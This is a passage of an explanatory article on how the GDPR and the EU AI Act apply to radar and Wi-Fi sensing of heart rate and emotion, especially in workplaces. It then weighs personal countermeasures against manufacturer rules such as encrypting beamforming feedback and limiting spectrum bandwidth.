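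The GDPR exempts purely household activities. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply the household exemption to a home security camera that also filmed a public street, because the camera pointed outwards from its owner's private space. The same reasoning should apply to a radar that someone aims through a neighbour's wall.

The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, to include data that does not identify anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain this definition and list heartbeats among the characteristics that can supply biometric data. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes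 the products at issue, including earbuds and chest straps that measure heart rate variability and breathing rate. A hidden radar could collect much the same data without the worker's cooperation.

The ban would therefore cover only some of the monitoring by Rice University's hypothetical employer, who uses radar to track breaks, engagement and stress. Under the guidelines, an employer may not measure anxiety or boredom, assess motivation, or justify general stress monitoring as a health measure. An employer may monitor stress where it creates a specific danger, such as around dangerous machinery, but may not use the data to judge performance. The ban does not cover pain and fatigue, which count as physical states rather than emotions. It also does not cover radar that only records pulse rates or detects when a desk is empty, though the GDPR still applies. The European Commission (2025) describes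 the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

The Act also bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, sexuality, sex life or trade union membership. A system that sorts people by health data is instead classed as "high-risk", according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's guidance by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The class also includes remote identification without a person's active participation, and emotion recognition outside work and education. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, from heise online, reports that draft guidance gives the example of a smartwatch that detects feelings while tracking heart rate. A home radar that did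 the same would presumably be high-risk too.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the biometric uses above and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also lets manufacturers keep selling a model first marketed before the relevant date, without meeting the new requirements, as long as they do not significantly change its design. A company could therefore launch an emotion-sensing radar in November 2027 and keep selling identical units for years.

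Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have generally had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission explains on its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* page that people are increasingly exposed to these systems without knowing it.

### Countermeasures or rules for sensors

The best argument for personal countermeasures is that these laws depend on someone discovering the sensor. Workers cannot complain about a radar in their computer if they never learn about it, and burglars will not disclose the sensors they use. A countermeasure can work against an operator who ignores the law or lives in a country without one, and it is available before December 2027. Where the state itself does the sensing, as KIT fears could happen to protesters, people may have nobody to complain to.

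Countermeasures wrongly put the burden on the person being observed, who has to buy a device, wear it correctly and accept that it may fail without warning, while the operator pays nothing. An employer can also forbid such devices at work. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition is limited to work and education because of the imbalance of power there, and that same imbalance makes it hard for a worker to insist on wearing one. Even a perfect device would protect only its wearer and could disturb other people's monitors.

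A rule for manufacturers protects everyone within range of their products, including people who have never heard of radio sensing. Han and colleagues call for security standards written specifically for radio sensing. One obvious candidate is to require Wi-Fi devices to encrypt the beamforming feedback they now send openly. Encryption would stop strangers from collecting movement data from that feedback, though not from using their own radar, and it would not degrade anybody's connection or falsify a medical reading.

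Spectrum rules already affect what such a radar can do, although regulators did not write them for privacy. Akinwale and colleagues report that American rules allow a radar to use the band from 57 to 71 GHz at up to 10 milliwatts, or the band from 61 to 61.5 GHz at up to 10 watts. Range resolution is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, so the wide band can separate objects about 1 cm apart and the narrow one only objects 30 cm apart. Limiting bandwidth would make a worn decoy harder to separate from the chest behind it, though it would not stop a radar from reading a pulse.

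Regulation is suited to operators that can be identified and penalised, such as employers, landlords and internet providers. A company that breaks the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A countermeasure may be the only protection against a hidden operator. A worn device that emits no radio waves poses the fewest legal problems and the least risk to neighbours. Regulators could help by stating whether people may use passive panels and altered training signals at home, and what tests a device must pass before it is used near medical monitors. GRAW needs the cooperation of chip and router makers, who have little reason to build in a function that might be illegal to switch on.
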